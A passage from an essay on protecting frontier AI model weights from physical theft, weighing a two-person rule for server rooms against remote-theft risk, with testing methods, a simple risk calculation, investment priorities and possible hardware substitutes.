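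The most common failure is probably a second person who signs without checking the work. The records may show two signatures seconds apart, or camera footage may show the witness across the room while the technician works. The test with the wrong serial number is easy to run, but passing it a few times is weak evidence that a witness checks reliably. A witness who misses one error in ten has about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row.

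Working conditions may cause people to miss errors. After one root key ceremony, participants worried that carbon dioxide in the crowded room might be affecting their thinking, and ICANN suggested more frequent breaks. A witness on the eighth repair of a shift in a loud server hall may have similar trouble concentrating.

The staged drive removals suggested earlier can also test the guards if they continue to the exit, using a drive that contains no weights. The NIST control on preventing exfiltration, which Thiergart and colleagues include, already calls for regular tests of whether data can get out. The guards' supervisor should know about the test in advance, especially if the guards are armed.

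### An intruder in the door system

The door system is also a computer, and if it is on the office network, an intruder who steals an administrator's password might be able to add a badge, reduce the number of people the door requires from two to one, and delete the record afterwards. An accomplice could then enter alone without leaving anything unusual in the log.

IANA makes such changes hard to do remotely. Its system administrator programs the door system from inside the guarded safe room, escorted by the ceremony administrator and a witness. Only the system administrator has the programming codes, and only the escorts can give access to the room. The system administrator then prints the list of users for a manager to review. IANA repeats the review every year and after each ceremony.

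This makes removing people slower. When someone leaves, IANA destroys their card, but normally deletes their access only when the three staff members are next at the site for another reason. That delay may be acceptable with a few ceremonies a year. A developer whose staff change every week could let administrators remove access remotely, but require a site visit to add it.

The logs need protection as well. IANA sends door records both to its own staff and to the outside monitoring company, so an intruder would have to alter two copies. It also treats a lost connection to the monitoring system as an intrusion, because a thief could otherwise cut the line and blame a technical fault.

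The joint procedure creates a new weakness, because the door system now has to receive approved requests from the approval software. If the software could open the door by itself, an intruder in the software could let people in. The software should only send a signed permit that expires after the visit. The door system checks the signature and still requires both badges, so a permit alone can't open the door. The connection should carry data only towards the door, so that an intruder in the door system can't use it to reach the approval software.

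A developer can have testers start from an ordinary office laptop and try to reach the door system. If they succeed, they can add the fake user and see how many days pass before a reviewer finds it. They can also delete one entry from the main log to see whether anyone compares it with the second copy. Finally, they can unplug the monitoring line for ten minutes to see whether anyone calls, because if nobody does, a thief could also unplug it without prompting a call.

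## How much the rule lowers the risk of theft, and when to add it

Even a well-run two-person rule controls only physical access to the room, so how much it lowers the total risk of theft depends on how well the developer has protected the weights from remote access.

### A simple risk calculation

Let r be the chance that somebody steals the weights remotely within a year, and p the chance that somebody steals them through physical access to the room in the same year. The weights stay safe only if neither theft happens. If the two are independent, the chance of that is (1 − r)(1 − p), so the total risk of theft is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p).

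Nobody has published real values for any developer, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose p is 2%, and the rule cuts it to 0.5% because the second person stops three out of four thefts. If r is 30%, the total risk falls from 31.4% to about 30.4%. If the developer has already cut r to 1%, the same rule lowers the total from about 3.0% to 1.5%.

The two gains are similar in percentage points (about 1 and 1.5). But a developer with weak network security can get much more for its money by reducing r. Cutting r from 30% to 25% would lower the total risk by almost five points, more than four times as much as the rule would.

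This calculation treats the two kinds of theft as separate events, but a capable attacker will look for the easiest way in, so the risk is the larger of r and p. With r at 30%, the rule changes nothing, because the attacker would use the network anyway. With r at 1%, the rule lowers the risk from 2% to 1%. It can't lower it further, because the attacker then switches to the network.

| Remote risk (r) | Total risk without and with the rule, independent routes | Total risk without and with the rule, attacker picks the easiest route |
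|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31.4% → 30.4% | 30% → 30% |
| 10% | 11.8% → 10.5% | 10% → 10% |
| 2% | 4.0% → 2.5% | 2% → 2% |
| 1% | 3.0% → 1.5% | 2% → 1% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% → 1.0% | 2% → 0.5% |

The last column applies to a state, which can hack, bribe or do both, but not to a disgruntled technician who can't break into a network. For the technician, r is close to zero, so the rule cuts the risk by three-quarters however many software flaws the developer has left unfixed. This is the best argument for adopting the rule early, although encrypting every drive and searching people at the exit would stop many of the same thefts with fewer staff.

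The calculation also leaves out attacks that combine the two routes. Suppose half of the 1% remote risk comes from intruders who need a device planted in the room. If the second person also stops three-quarters of those plantings, r falls to about 0.6%, and the total risk, assuming the routes are independent, is 1.1% instead of 1.5%. The three-quarters figure is probably optimistic, since an altered cable is harder to spot than a missing drive.

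It also doesn't count the value of detecting tampering. A custodian who reports a strange part may expose an operation that has been running for months, including the part that runs over the network. But each extra custodian is also one more person a recruiter can approach.

### The order of investment

These numbers suggest the following order for a developer with a limited budget:

1. Patch software quickly, require hardware keys at login, restrict the management controllers and check suppliers.
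2. Find every copy of the weights, delete the ones nobody needs and encrypt the rest.
3. Require several people to approve copying the weights or releasing their keys, limit outgoing data, and search people for drives at the exit.
4. Add the second person, starting with the key room and the sites that hold the most capable models.

Recent news supports putting the remote routes first. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list incidents from a few weeks of autumn 2026, including a breach at the password manager 1Password, a supply chain attack on LiteLLM (a tool for connecting software to AI models), and a breach at the AI hosting company Fireworks that also hit Cursor, Notion and Uber.

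RAND's levels follow roughly the same order, with supervised access required only at SL5. RAND generally recommends putting mature, effective versions of one level's controls in place before spending on the next, because cost and effort rise significantly with each level. It also warns that strong protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. These recommendations are compatible if the first applies to the order of work and the second to the finished system. A developer could then add the presence rule last, but having a strong network wouldn't justify leaving it out.

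RAND makes an exception for organizations that must move up several security levels within a few years. They may need to identify the slowest measures and start on them before finishing the lower levels. Frontier developers may well be in that position, since OpenAI and Anthropic have reached SL3 at most, according to Faisal.

### Why buildings and vetting cannot wait

The SL5 task force built its draft around this exception. Thiergart and colleagues limited the first version to measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing facilities, buying hardware and building organizational capabilities, because nobody can add these at short notice. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. That may be enough time to hire guards and write procedures, but not to rebuild a data centre.

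Hardware may have the least flexible schedule. A chip maker has to include security features before the design goes to the factory, so a developer that wants tamper protection must ask for it while the chip is being designed. IAPS similarly says that building security into a data centre from the start is simpler, cheaper and sometimes the only option.

The schedule is also tight. The draft is mainly about a developer close to automating AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. In May 2025, Thiergart said that the infrastructure work needed to happen within one to two years and that the field was probably about three years late.

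This is a good argument for preparing early, but not for sending people in pairs now. The presence rule is quick to introduce, since a manager can tell technicians to work in pairs from next Monday. The measures that make the rule hard to evade take years: a separate room with a controlled entrance, enough vetted custodians, and a host that has agreed to the terms. The developer can pay for those first and add the second person later.

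A developer still designing its site can prepare for the rule by putting the machines that hold weights behind one door, instead of scattering them across a hall, and by leaving space for a vestibule and cameras. It must also decide whether to guard only against theft of weights and keys or also against sabotage and theft of research ideas, because Thiergart and colleagues would choose the building requirements on that basis. Soundproof walls, for example, help protect conversations about training methods but do little to prevent someone from stealing a file of weights.

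A developer should start using the rule when the risk of remote theft has fallen close to the risk of physical theft, or when isolating the network brings more people into the room. It could also start before training a model whose theft would do far more damage than theft of its current one, because each percentage point of risk would then matter more, even though the percentages stay the same.

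Preparing early may turn out to be a waste if better technology makes the second person unnecessary before the building opens.

### What could replace the second person

#### Hardware that cannot release the weights

The most promising substitute is the sealed module in RAND's SL5 benchmark; the module would run a model without outputting its weights. *AI Security Priorities*, which draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts, ranks this "secure weight module" eighth among its most important areas for progress. The proposed device has no operating system or general-purpose instructions, and it stores the weights in memory that the developer can write to only once. Questions and answers are kept in a separate memory, and fixed circuits between the two keep weight data from reaching the outputs.

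Hardware security modules like those that guard the internet's root key contain fairly simple chips, but a module for model weights has to fit the equivalent of a full GPU inside the tamper-resistant case. *AI Security Priorities* estimates that the full module is several years from production, and cites estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against the most capable states would by itself take 18 months to four years.

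A working module would remove much of the reason for a presence rule in rooms that only run finished models. A thief might still carry off a whole module and use the model inside, unless the module couldn't run elsewhere. The design covers only inference, so training and research machines would still hold weights that someone could steal. It doesn't yet prevent distillation, and neither does having a second person present.

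*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a related commercial product, chips from the company Taalas that have one model's weights built permanently into the silicon. They produce about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times as fast as a GPU. There is no weight file on a drive to steal, but anyone who steals a chip has a working copy of the model, and the factory presumably needs the weights to make the chips. Retraining the model would mean making new chips, so this approach suits a finished model better than one still in development.

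Confidential computing is much further along, but it still depends on a guarded room, as do newer schemes built on it. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about a model and how a system runs it, explicitly excludes from its threat model attackers who tap the memory connections or swap the GPUs.

#### Tamper-evident enclosures

Seals and tamper-evident cases are available now and cost little. They show that somebody has opened a machine, which helps against a planted device if an inspector checks them before the device has served its purpose. If somebody steals a drive, a broken seal only reveals the theft afterward.

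Repairs are also a problem, because every repair breaks the seal and a technician working alone would also apply the new one. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to check how AI chips are used when the parties don't trust each other. The design doesn't rely on seals alone, and access control, guarding and inspection are prerequisites. Seals make a second person's work easier to check, but somebody independent still has to apply and inspect them.

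#### Fewer copies

In the earlier calculation, keeping the weights at fewer sites lowered the risk about as much as the rule did. RAND considers centralizing the copies critical from SL2 up because many other controls depend on it. Serving customers makes centralizing difficult. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that inference has to spread across rented chips, shared data centres and distant locations, whereas training usually runs on more uniform clusters that developers control more tightly.

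That could change for the most capable models. Thiergart and colleagues expect the economic value of frontier models to come increasingly from internal research rather than sales. A developer could keep a model used this way at one or two sites without losing customers. The rule would still be needed, but it would cost less because there would be fewer rooms to guard.

#### Fewer visits

A developer can also group repairs so that people go in less often, and a robot could eventually swap out the drives. Robots that can maintain a whole AI data centre without human help still appear to be some way off. They would also let an intruder carry out part of a physical theft remotely, by taking control of a robot and making it pull a drive. Someone would still have to collect the drive from the building.

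The secure inference data centres that RAND proposed in August 2026, which would restrict physical access, are closer to being built. RAND says developers can build them with proven technology, and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes. The two-person rule would be easy to follow there, and a lone visitor would stand out.

### The objection that the rule is for show

A critic could say that developers would adopt the rule mainly because it looks good, since two people with badges beside a locked cage are easier to show to an investor or a regulator than a well-configured login system. If the risk of remote theft is 30%, the rule barely changes the total risk of theft, and it may make managers feel safer than they are.

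*AI Security Priorities* gives this objection some indirect support. It doesn't discuss two-person rules, but it warns that companies can optimize for what auditors measure without becoming much more secure. None of its ten most important areas concerns who may enter a server room. However, the list covers areas where the field needs to make progress, so we wouldn't expect it to include a rule that needs no new technology.

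People do steal and tamper with things in buildings. Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, reports an expert estimate that thieves took more than $100 million worth of AI data centre components between June and late October 2026. They took equipment, not weights, but the thefts show that physical controls at sites or in supply chains can fail. Lawfare points out that American and Chinese companies rent space in the same data centres, where an attacker could walk in and plant a spying device or alter hardware.

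Insiders are also a concern. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) covers an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI, which researchers see as a reason for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Because the allegation is about recording and not copying weights, it supports taking insiders seriously more than it supports the two-person rule.

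A given developer's rule may still be for show. The critic is right about a company that pays for a second person while its servers run unpatched software, or that never checks whether the second person is watching. The staged drive removals suggested earlier would give the company a rough value for p. If the second person catches only one theft in four, instead of three in four, p falls only to 1.5%. If r is 1% and the routes are independent, the total risk falls from 3.0% to 2.5%. The developer would then probably do better to retrain its custodians or spend the money on searches at the exit.
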